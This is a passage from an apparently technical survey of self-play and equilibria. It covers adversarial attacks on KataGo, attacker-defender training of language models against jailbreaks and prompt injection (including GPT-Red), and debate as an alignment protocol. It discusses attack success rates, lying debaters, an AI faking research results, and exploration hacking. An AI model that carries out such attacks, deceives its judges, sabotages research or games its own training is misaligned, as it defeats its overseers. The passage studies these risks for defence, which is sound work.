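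The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The same adversary lost all 1,000 test games against the patched program, so by the calculation above, the program's loss rate against this adversary was almost certainly below 0.3 per cent.

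They then trained a second adversary, which won all 1,048 of its games against the patched program running without search. This adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

More search makes KataGo less exploitable but does not remove the weakness. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before choosing a move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched version. This gives a lower bound on exploitability of about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. The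 95 per cent confidence interval for the adversary's win rate is about 58 to 84 per cent, so KataGo was exploitable at that level too.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but human amateurs easily beat the adversary because they see the threat to the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

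Self-play had therefore made KataGo superhuman without bringing it close to equilibrium. Idealised forms of self-play converge to equilibrium in theory, but they use exact best responses or averages that KataGo's training lacks. In KataGo's self-play, neither side could attack a ring effectively, so misjudging one probably did little harm and training didn't correct the mistake. The result also goes against the idealised spinning-top account, in which a strong policy beats every policy from a lower level.

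### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and its win rate recovered to 47 per cent against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One of these two was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. About 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, a much larger share than in the official training.

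| Version of KataGo | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
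| After nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |

After the arms race, KataGo could reliably beat every earlier adversary it had trained against. Testing it only on those adversaries would have made the defence look successful. The new adversary in the last row was trained without access to the intermediate versions, using less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended program, and it still found a variation of the ring attack. The variations look alike to humans and are about equally easy for them to stop, but KataGo had apparently not learned a general rule for judging rings.

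The attack without a ring gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then can't make the recapture it needs, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

The win rates of 42 and 47 per cent show that KataGo makes mistakes that a human wouldn't, since a player this weak should almost never beat a superhuman one. But these win rates don't give a positive lower bound on exploitability, because any best response would win at least half its games.

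The third defence tested whether the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small local patches. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Ring attacks beat this program too. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, because an agent that only plays equally strong opponents that choose moves the same way may explore too little and settle in a local equilibrium. That would fit the results, but their experiments don't test it directly.

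*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) is another effort to improve Go networks with transformers, and one of its tests is the original ring adversary. Beating that adversary would be weak evidence that the vulnerability is fixed, because KataGo's later networks also learned to beat it and then lost to retrained versions of it.

None of the three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested withstood a newly trained adversary. Some did make attacks require more computation, especially when KataGo searched more. Since exact exploitability can't feasibly be computed in Go, Tseng and colleagues propose using the computation needed to train a winning adversary as one measure of robustness. A developer could then aim to make attacks require too much computation to be practical, even if the agent is not near equilibrium. Wang and colleagues suggest that regret-based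 methods or leagues of varied opponents might be more robust than plain self-play, but would require more computation.

### Self-play with hidden information

Much recent self-play in games with hidden information uses policy-gradient methods, which play out games and make an action more likely if the result was better than expected. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) point out a source of noise in the usual estimate of how much better than expected the result was.

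Suppose the max player in matching pennies shows heads and the min player tosses a fair coin. Heads is no better or worse than tails, but the usual estimate of its advantage after a single round can be +1 or −1, depending on the min player's toss. This happens even if the learner knows the exact average score from every state. The noise doesn't fade during training, because equilibrium play in such games is random.

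The method trains a second network to predict the value of each action, and replaces the opponent's sampled action with an average over all the actions the opponent might have taken. If the predictions are exact, the estimate for heads is 0 every time. The second network can use hidden information during training, but the players never see that information.

In medium-sized games, where exact best responses can be calculated, the new method's policies were more than 15 per cent less exploitable than those of carefully tuned earlier methods. In no-limit hold'em, Fan and Farina report a positive win rate against Slumbot, which is much weaker evidence. The older limit hold'em programs showed that an agent can do well in matches and still be highly exploitable, and Slumbot itself loses heavily to opponents designed to exploit it.

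The same difficulty affects Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. Self-play has produced strong Stratego programs, but the game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's, according to a figure Wang and colleagues cite. Fan and Farina note that in games this large, researchers usually judge an agent by matches against fixed opponents.

DeepMind's Stratego program used regularised Nash dynamics, a form of regularisation with a moving reference policy. *GARIP* (2026) compares this method with one whose reference is a running average, in a smaller game where players collect coins. It freezes each trained agent and trains a new opponent against it. The new opponents scored −11.07 against regularised Nash dynamics and −11.29 against the running-average method, but +7.83 against a method with a fixed reference.

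If the game treats both players alike, and so has a value of 0, the positive score shows a real weakness in the fixed-reference agent. The negative scores don't measure exploitability, which is never below 0. An opponent that copied the frozen agent would score 0 on average, so the trained opponents did worse than a copy would have. The two agents may be robust, or just hard for this kind of opponent to learn against. *GARIP* acknowledges a related problem, that an agent can look robust on this measure by playing passively, and therefore adds board games, where passivity offers no such advantage. In one of its board-game tests, plain self-play without any reference policy was the hardest to exploit.

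### Training to reduce exploitability

Developers can also try to reduce exploitability directly during training by adjusting both policies to make the gap smaller, which is called exploitability descent. In matching pennies, following the slope of the gap, |x| + |y|, downwards moves both biases towards 0 without circling. Unfortunately, each step requires a best response to each player's current policy.

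One could try to train these best responses at the same time as the policies. Let y' be the response to x, and x' the response to y. The estimated gap for the score xy is then

xy' − x'y.

The policies x and y are trained to lower this number, and the responses x' and y' are trained to raise it. This new problem contains two copies of the original game, one between x and y' and one between y and x'. Without limits on the choices, the players in each copy circle each other just as the two original players did.

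*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) attributes this to forgetting, because y' has to learn the opposite response from scratch whenever x changes sign. The paper proposes two remedies. The first is to train a network that takes the current policies as input and produces a response to each. The network can learn to answer a positive x with y' = 1 and a negative x with y' = −1, and it keeps both answers as x changes. The second is to keep several responses for each player, ten in the paper's experiments, and train the policies against whichever does best. The better responses receive more training, but all ten receive some, because otherwise one response could win every comparison early on and the others would never improve.

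Both methods did better than earlier ones on a range of games with continuous choices and on generative adversarial networks. But if the policies are neural networks, the response network has to take all their weights as input, which would be impractical for very large networks.

The learned responses also give only a lower bound on the gap, and training pushes this bound down. Training can do this by making the policies harder to exploit, or by moving them towards policies that the learned responses exploit poorly. The second case resembles the earlier min player that learned to exploit its opponent's starting point and became vulnerable to all other opponents. A low estimate at the end of training therefore doesn't show that the policies are hard to exploit. Developers still need to freeze the policies and test them against opponents that took no part in the training.

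## Language models trained as attacker and defender

Testing a frozen agent against a new opponent can reveal a weakness but doesn't fix it. Developers of language models, neural networks that generate text, therefore often train an attacker and a defender together. The attacker writes text to make the defender fail, for example by answering a harmful request or obeying instructions planted in a web page. A judge, usually another language model, scores the result. The attacker earns reward for causing a failure. The defender earns reward for resisting while still doing its task, because otherwise it could win every round by refusing everything.

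### Rewards that are not exact opposites

In a min-max game, the defender's reward would be the negative of the attacker's. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker could win just by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal.

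The AdvGame method gives the attacker a narrower aim. The attacker is trained to rewrite a request, without changing its meaning, so that the defender complies if the request is harmful and declines if it is harmless. The defender is trained to do the opposite in each case. Gibberish scores badly for both players.

Giving the attacker no reward for gibberish may improve training, but it removes the minimum result that an equilibrium guarantees the defender in a min-max game. Suppose defender A resists 95 per cent of rewritten requests, but certain inputs always make it produce gibberish. Defender B resists only 90 per cent but never produces gibberish. The attacker has no reason to use the inputs that cause gibberish, so A is the equilibrium choice. A vandal who only wants to disrupt the service can use them to make A fail every time. If the rewards were exact opposites, the attacker would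 have switched to those inputs, and A would not be an equilibrium policy.

The averaging argument fails too, because the players' payoffs no longer cancel when we add their regrets.

Some extra rewards preserve the min-max structure. Suppose the attacker receives g + a and the defender receives −g + b, where a depends only on the attacker's policy and b only on the defender's. Both players then have the same incentives as in a min-max game with the score g + a − b, since neither can influence the term the other controls. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards of this kind, which are opposite except for a bonus that the attacker gets for writing in the required format.

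### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, is an attacker trained mainly to find prompt injections, instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working for someone else. OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a training loop in which the attacker and several defenders learn simultaneously:

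1. The system picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a single search result.
2. The attacker receives a goal, tries out drafts on the defender and submits one.
3. Automatic checks give a reward of 0 to any submission that breaks the rules.
4. The defender carries out its task with the submitted text in place.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models, making outputs that earned a high reward more likely.

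The attacker's reward usually depends on whether the attack achieved its goal, and the defender's on whether it completed the original task, so the two rewards are not opposites. For example, if the defender ignores the attack but makes an unrelated mistake, both players fail.

To study how the two sides learn, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments with a defender from the GPT-5 series. The attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to resist the current approach, then recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker used simple approaches early in training and more complex ones later.

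Dips and recoveries could also come from cycling, with the attacker returning to old approaches that the defender no longer resisted. To test this, Wallace and colleagues matched saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender on one type of task. Later attackers were nearly always stronger against every version of the defender. The defender's resistance to separate test attacks also rose fairly steadily. Both results are good evidence against a simple cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

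They are not evidence that training reached an equilibrium. If a later attacker beats an early defender more often than the early attacker did, the early attacker could have gained by changing its policy, so the early pair was not an equilibrium. The last pair cannot be tested this way because there is no later attacker.

Training against a single defender often made the attacker collapse onto a narrow class of attacks. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders, much as game-playing programs train against populations of opponents. If the defenders resist different attacks, the attacker has to find each one's weaknesses. In a demonstration with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent. When only the attacker was trained, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained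 with and was more likely to collapse.

The full-scale GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of earlier models. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, which also trained on many ordinary tasks. The two models did not train against each other as equals, so the smaller experiments are better evidence of how two learners behave together.

In a held-out exercise based on a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6. The exercise left out the other safeguards around a deployed model, so real attackers might succeed less often. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the same competition, once the researchers had corrected one grading error.

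Other tests were harder. Wallace and colleagues set aside the strongest half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks, some whole datasets and the domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6's success rate on these ended between just over 50 per cent and 89 per cent. Some of the failures may be grading errors, but the 4 per cent figure doesn't apply to every kind of test.

All these figures come from the developer, and Wallace and colleagues do not report a gap to equilibrium. One attacker's success rate is only a lower bound on the best possible attacker's. GPT-Red was trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and could adapt to GPT-5.6 only by trying out drafts during the exercise. A new attacker trained against a frozen GPT-5.6 might do better, as retrained adversaries did against KataGo.

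### The equilibrium in AdvGame

AdvGame, first released in December 2025, does define an equilibrium. It pulls each player towards a reference policy, the model that the player started as, with strength β. The defender's best policy for a given prompt then makes the probability of each answer proportional to

(its probability under the reference policy) × e^(reward/β).

Only one policy satisfies this for each prompt, and it doesn't depend on how often the attacker uses that prompt. Given the defender's policy, the same argument gives a single best policy for the attacker. Paulus and colleagues conclude that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium.

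The proof assumes that both players optimise exactly and use tabular policies, which store a separate set of probabilities for every possible prompt. In a network, the same weights produce the answers to all prompts, so improving one answer can make another worse. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists, but not that training will reach it.

In the theorem, the equilibrium defender knows the original request, but in the experiments, the trained defender sees only the attacker's rewritten prompt. If the same prompt could come from either a harmful or a harmless request, the trained defender's best answer depends on how often each kind of request leads to that prompt, just as a poker player's best reply to a bet depends on how often the opponent bluffs. The defender's best policy then depends on the attacker's, so the two-step proof doesn't apply directly. AdvGame rejects rewrites that change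 a request's meaning, which should make such ambiguity less common.

### Is a defender at equilibrium safe on every prompt?

Wen and colleagues claim a stronger guarantee for MAGIC, released in February 2026. They use a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never uses. An answer counts as safe if its reward is at least 0. Their theorem assumes every prompt has at least one safe answer, such as a refusal. Under this assumption, the equilibrium defender answers every prompt safely.

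This is true, but it follows almost directly from the definition. If a defender sometimes gave an unsafe answer, it could raise its reward by refusing instead, so it would not be giving a best response. Any defender that responds optimally to every prompt is therefore safe, whether or not it trained against an attacker. In practice, the attacker supplies prompts on which the defender still responds badly.

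An ordinary equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee. If the rewards are exact opposites and the attacker can choose any prompt, the defender's average reward on each prompt must be at least 0, because the defender can get at least 0 by always refusing, and the attacker would switch to any prompt where the defender did worse. But if a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe one −1, an average of 0 allows unsafe answers half the time. This can happen at equilibrium if the defender can earn at most 0 on some other prompt.

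AdvGame's equilibrium doesn't rule out unsafe answers either, because the formula for the defender's policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a positive number. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt unsafely 30 per cent of the time, and a safe answer earns 1 more than an unsafe one. With β = 0.5, the equilibrium defender still answers unsafely about 5.5 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, this falls to about 0.002 per cent.

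Even a small error weakens MAGIC's guarantee. Suppose again that safe answers earn 1 and unsafe ones −1, and that the defender's average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible on every prompt. The defender may then answer any given prompt unsafely up to 1 per cent of the time. An attacker who can submit the same prompt 100 times, with independent answers, has up to a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

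Training doesn't establish even this, because it covers only a sample of prompts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by freezing one player while the other trains, then swapping. The theorem also treats the reward as a function of the prompt and answer alone, but part of the defender's reward depends on whether the original request was harmful, which the defender has to infer from the rewritten prompt.

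The experiments confirm that the trained defender is not at this equilibrium. On harmful prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection, MAGIC reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 70.1 to 19.8 per cent. At equilibrium, the rate would have been 0. The same judge provided the training rewards and graded the test, so a stricter definition of safety doesn't explain the difference. A separate test spread attacks over several turns of conversation and counted a success if any of ten approaches worked. There, the success rate fell only from 94.9 to 85.4 per cent.

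Wen and colleagues nevertheless describe training as reaching an equilibrium. They tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other and found that the attacker gradually stopped finding better attacks. This result is limited to one attacker and one training method, so it doesn't rule out a better attacker.

### Alternating training without an equilibrium

In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues also train the players in alternation. They use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several outputs for the same task and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In most experiments, each player trained for ten steps before the other took over. The main text doesn't define an equilibrium or prove a convergence theorem.

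The attacker trains alone before joint training begins. Resisting weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones, so when both players start from scratch, the defender quickly dominates and then has little to learn from. With a trained attacker, the rewards fluctuated at first and settled after about 500 steps.

The settled rewards hid the fact that the attacker had collapsed onto a narrow set of approaches. Two techniques for keeping its outputs random did not fix this. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this narrow training is why the defender did worse on unfamiliar attacks. For one collection of attacks found on the internet, the attacks' success rate fell only from 39.3 to about 25 per cent.

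The table compares the three methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with an attacker of the same size. The last column gives the success rate of attacks from WildJailbreak.

| Method | Equilibrium | Main assumptions | Before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) | Unique Nash equilibrium with a pull towards reference policies | Tabular policies, exact optimisation | 69.6% → 8.5% |
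| MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) | Subgame-perfect equilibrium | Exact best response to every prompt, a safe answer always available | 70.1% → 19.8% |
| Alternating GRPO (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | None defined | No theorem | 85.9% → 31.7% |

These results can't be used to rank the methods. The same untrained model scores 69.6 per cent in one paper and 85.9 per cent in another, so the test conditions must differ. The training requests also differ, since those for AdvGame and MAGIC came from WildJailbreak, while Bullwinkel and colleagues took their harmful requests from elsewhere. The alternating GRPO figure improves to 21.2 per cent with a 14-billion-weight attacker.

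The result also varies between runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated a version of their experiment with three random seeds and obtained an average of 21.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Without the attacker's initial training, the average rose to 32.1 per cent and the standard deviation to 16.9 points. These runs lasted only 300 steps, so they may have stopped before the rewards settled. Three runs are far too few to estimate delta, the probability of failure.

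The evidence on whether the attacker needs to keep learning is mixed. In AdvGame, the WildJailbreak figure was 16.6 per cent with a frozen attacker, about twice the figure with a learning one. In MAGIC, freezing the attacker lowered the WildJailbreak figure from 19.8 to 12.7 per cent. But the defender trained against the frozen attacker refused more harmless requests, and its compliance on one test fell from 94.5 to 81.2 per cent. Training the attacker in MAGIC seems to have improved the balance between safety and usefulness, rather than safety alone.

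Refusals of harmless requests also matter when judging AdvGame. When Paulus and colleagues used it to train a different model, Llama3.1-8B, the model's compliance with harmless requests in WildJailbreak fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent.

AdvGame also tested its defenders with established methods that search for attacks on a particular model. Two methods that produce readable text succeeded 7.2 and 10.0 per cent of the time against the trained Qwen model. A third, which isn't restricted to readable text, succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time. AdvGame's attacker stays close to ordinary language, so the defender had little practice against anything else. Even an exact equilibrium between the two players wouldn't guarantee protection against an opponent with options the attacker never had.

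### Cycling between a question-setter and a solver

Some pairs of language models train to improve reasoning rather than safety, with one model setting questions and the other solving them. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studies one such method, R-Zero, in which the solver answers each question several times. The setter's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is the smaller of s and 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer.

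The setter's reward is highest when half the solver's answers to a question agree. The setter earns nothing if all the answers agree, because the question is too easy, and little if hardly any agree. The solver earns a reward for giving the most common answer. The two models' interests are therefore partly opposed and partly shared, so the min-max theorems don't apply.

R-Zero's performance improved for about three rounds, then drifted back towards the original model's. Training penalised the setter for repeating itself within a batch of questions, but not for returning to questions from earlier rounds. Li and colleagues found that the penalty fell during training even as new questions increasingly resembled old ones, a pattern they call mode cycling. Many questions were also worded differently but needed nearly the same reasoning.

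Their remedy is a memory of past questions. The setter loses reward if a new question is too similar to an old one, and about 30 per cent of the solver's training material comes from earlier rounds. The method translates each question into a short program so that it can compare the reasoning instead of the wording. With these changes, a 4-billion-weight model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 before this training to 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five.

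The result resembles the forgetting that makes players cycle through moves in rock-paper-scissors, and storing past play helps in both cases. But Li and colleagues measured how often questions recurred, not how much either model could gain by changing its policy. The setter may have reused old questions because nothing discouraged repetition.

### Games between two policies

Preference games fit min-max theory more closely. Two policies answer the same prompt, and the score is the probability that a judge prefers the max player's answer, so one policy's gain is exactly the other's loss.

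This setup can handle preferences that no single scale of quality can represent. Suppose judges prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 60 per cent of comparisons. No set of scores can match all three preferences, but the game still has an equilibrium, in which each player gives each answer a third of the time. More generally, an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy.

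Munos and colleagues developed this approach in 2024 as Nash learning from human feedback. Paulus and colleagues explain that it also pulls both policies towards a reference policy. When policies are tabular, the resulting game is strongly convex-concave, so it has a unique equilibrium. The learning rule, Nash-MD, repeatedly finds a policy that does well against a mixture of the current policy and the reference, while staying close to that mixture.

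The mixture multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them. For example, suppose the current policy gives one of two answers with probability 0.9 and the reference gives it with probability 0.5. With equal weights, the two answers receive √(0.9 × 0.5) and √(0.1 × 0.5). Scaling these to add up to 1 gives the first answer a probability of 0.75.

For tabular policies, Munos and colleagues proved that the current policy converges to the equilibrium, so the players don't need to average their past policies. A language model has too many possible answers for the mixture to be computed exactly, so practical versions often use a running average of the network's weights instead. The proof doesn't cover that substitution.

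Paulus and colleagues adapted this method to attack and defence, with one preference game between two defender policies and another between two attacker policies. The games are linked because each side's best policy depends on the other side's. Each update should use the other game's equilibrium policy, which is unknown during training, so the method uses the current mixture as a guess. In the experiments, this worked about as well as the main version of AdvGame. The convergence proof for two policies doesn't extend to these four, and whether they converge remains open.

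## Debate: what follows if training reaches only an approximate equilibrium

A preference game needs a judge who can tell which of two answers is better. Debate is a proposal for questions that are too hard for the judge to assess alone. Two models argue about the answer, and the judge, a human or a model standing in for one, only has to decide who argued better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic rules:

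1. Both models see a question, and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
2. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner.

Each model tries to maximise its chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum, and developers can train the models by self-play.

### Why honesty should win under optimal play

The debate proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, both models should tell the truth at equilibrium, because an opponent would expose any lie.

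One of the paper's examples shows how a weak judge could settle a very hard question. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are among the first 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. That is about 10³⁰ numbers, too many for the judge to check, so Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 100 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

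Irving and colleagues prove that if the debaters play optimally, a judge with modest computing power can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. But the proof puts no limit on the debaters' abilities. In the example, Bob has to know the correct count for every range.

The judge's weaknesses can also let a lie win, even when both debaters play well. In a small experiment, one debater argued for the true digit in an image and the other for a false one. They revealed six pixels in total to a judge that couldn't see the rest. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, searching through thousands of continuations before each move, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time and the dishonest one won the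 rest.

### When play is only nearly optimal

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that debaters near equilibrium will sometimes miss arguments but won't try to mislead the judge, and they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

An epsilon-equilibrium limits how much a debater can lose by lying, but it doesn't directly limit how often the debater lies. Suppose two honest debaters each win half the time, and a lie lowers a debater's chance of winning by 0.3, to 20 per cent. A debater whose win rate is within 0.01 of the best possible can still lie on one question in 30. If each lie lowers the chance of winning by at least c, the share of lies is at most epsilon/c. If a lie lowers it by less than epsilon, a debater could lie every time.

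Irving and colleagues treat whether training gets near equilibrium as a separate question. They know of no theory showing that self-play would converge, and they describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins. They also require the debaters to be about equally strong, since an honest debater may be unable to refute a much stronger liar.

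### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debaters with limited computing power can also lose to an opponent whose claim they know is false. Suppose a large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he can only guess which one, and he loses if he guesses wrong.

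Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments emerged in practice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
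2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking the earlier ones into account. Random draws from his estimates settle the subclaims, which together imply an answer to the question.
4. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
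5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. In the primality example, he can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, which together imply that the number is certainly not prime. Alice could gain only if she knew which estimate was wrong and in which direction. She doesn't know this, and 90 per cent is correct on average for a range picked at random.

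### Provability and stability

An honest Alice can be sure of her reward only if two conditions hold. The first, provability, is that some policy available to her answers every subclaim correctly. It fails if she knows the answer only by intuition and can't support it step by step.

The second, stability, limits how much small errors in Bob's estimates can change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion requires all nine of its subclaims to be true. All nine are true, but Bob gives each a 0.1 chance of being false. If he also says that no two can be false together, the chance that at least one is false is 0.9, so his small errors nearly reverse the conclusion. If the conclusion instead requires only a majority of the subclaims, it fails only when at least five are false together, and the chance of that is at most 0.18.

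The stability factor, ρ, is the largest ratio of the change in the conclusion to the error in the estimates. It is 9 in the first case, which mathematical proofs resemble, and 1.8 in the second, which conclusions drawn from many separate studies resemble. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical steps to software that checks proofs.

In a debate with up to d rounds of subclaims, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, from 1/ρ^(d+1) for the opening answer to 1 for the final check. Suppose ρ = 2, d = 4, and Bob gives a true claim a probability of only 0.2, an error of 0.8. To remain consistent, he needs an error of at least 0.4 on some subclaim, then 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 in the following rounds. He gains 0.8/32 = 0.025 from the opening error but loses 0.05 at the human check, so he would have done better with honest estimates.

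An honest Alice needs stability to win, but Bob can resist a dishonest Alice without it. One way to get stability is to support each claim with many pieces of evidence and take a vote. The pieces must then be independent, which the protocol can't check. If they aren't independent, the guarantee against false answers fails as well.

### Right on at least 95 per cent of questions

The main result concerns a leader-follower equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a policy and Bob responds. On a question that meets both conditions, an honest Alice can guarantee herself a payoff of v = 1/ρ^(d+1). If she answers a share w of questions wrongly, Bob has a policy that keeps her average payoff at or below (1 − w)v plus a small term that accounts for his limited computing power.

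Each wrong answer therefore costs Alice about v. If neither player can gain more than alpha, and alpha is below epsilon × v, comparing the two payoffs gives

w < 2 epsilon + epsilon + 2 epsilon = 5 epsilon.

The first term allows for questions on which provability or stability fails, the second for Bob's limited computing power, and the third for the approximate equilibrium. With epsilon = 0.01, Alice is right with probability at least 95 per cent. The same comparison works for an ordinary equilibrium, because an honest Alice is guaranteed her payoff whatever Bob does.

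In this theorem, epsilon is the share of wrong answers tolerated, and alpha is the possible gain from deviating, which is usually called epsilon. There is no delta because the probability is over questions drawn from a fixed distribution, not over training runs. The theorem covers every sufficiently accurate equilibrium, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to find one. The wrong answers could all concern one subject, and a different mix of questions could lead to a larger share of them.

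Alpha has to be very small. With ρ = 2 and d = 4, v is 1/32 and alpha must be below about 0.0003. If the payoff from one debate has a standard deviation of 0.5, measuring Alice's average payoff to that accuracy takes about 2.6 million debates. With ρ = 9, it takes almost 10¹³ debates.

The proof also doesn't show how to train Bob. It constructs him using a form of gradient descent that needs the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run it. The proof relies on the resulting Bob being small relative to Alice, but his size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. For nine subclaims and the figures above, with constants set to 1, the formula gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10¹⁷ basic operations for each bit of the question, and each operation may consult Alice's policy. A trained Bob might need far fewer operations.

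These bounds come from a July 2026 revision that corrects an error in the original main theorem. The original paper gave 1 − 4 epsilon and required each condition to hold on all but a fraction epsilon × v/4 of questions, or about one in 12,800 in this example. The requirement is presumably this strict because Alice can lose much more than v when her argument breaks down.

### What the prover's payoff reveals

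Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that developers can use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. If Bob is close to a best response, the share of correct answers is at least payoff/v − 2 epsilon. With v = 1/32 and epsilon = 0.01, a payoff of 0.030 means Alice is right on at least 94 per cent of questions, while a payoff of 0.015 guarantees only 46 per cent. With the lower payoff, Alice may be giving wrong answers, or she may be giving correct answers that she cannot support with stable arguments.

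A high payoff for Alice is evidence that her answers are true only if Bob is strong, because she can get just as high a payoff with false answers against a badly trained Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend several updates to Bob for each update to Alice, as in two-timescale learning.

### The argument for a safe system

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask what else a developer would have to show before relying on such a model. Their example is a slightly superhuman AI system that does AI research for its developer in a data centre with no outside connection. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The argument depends on five claims:

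1. Policies that are at equilibrium and don't need unrealistic amounts of computation exist.
2. Training has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help either player.
3. This local equilibrium is approximately a global one.
4. At such an equilibrium, the system rarely makes errors.
5. The errors that remain are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

A proof such as the prover-estimator theorem would support the first claim. For the second, Buhl and colleagues would check that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable. These checks are weak evidence, since the score can hold steady while the policies keep changing. They would also do little to support the third claim, because a local equilibrium can be as bad for one player as (1, 1) was in the chasing game.

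Buhl and colleagues note that leader-follower games can be solved efficiently when every policy fits in a table, but that debate between neural networks isn't such a game. They have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck. They consider getting stuck a smaller danger than exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, but they call this ranking mostly a hunch.

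### Strategies that training never tries

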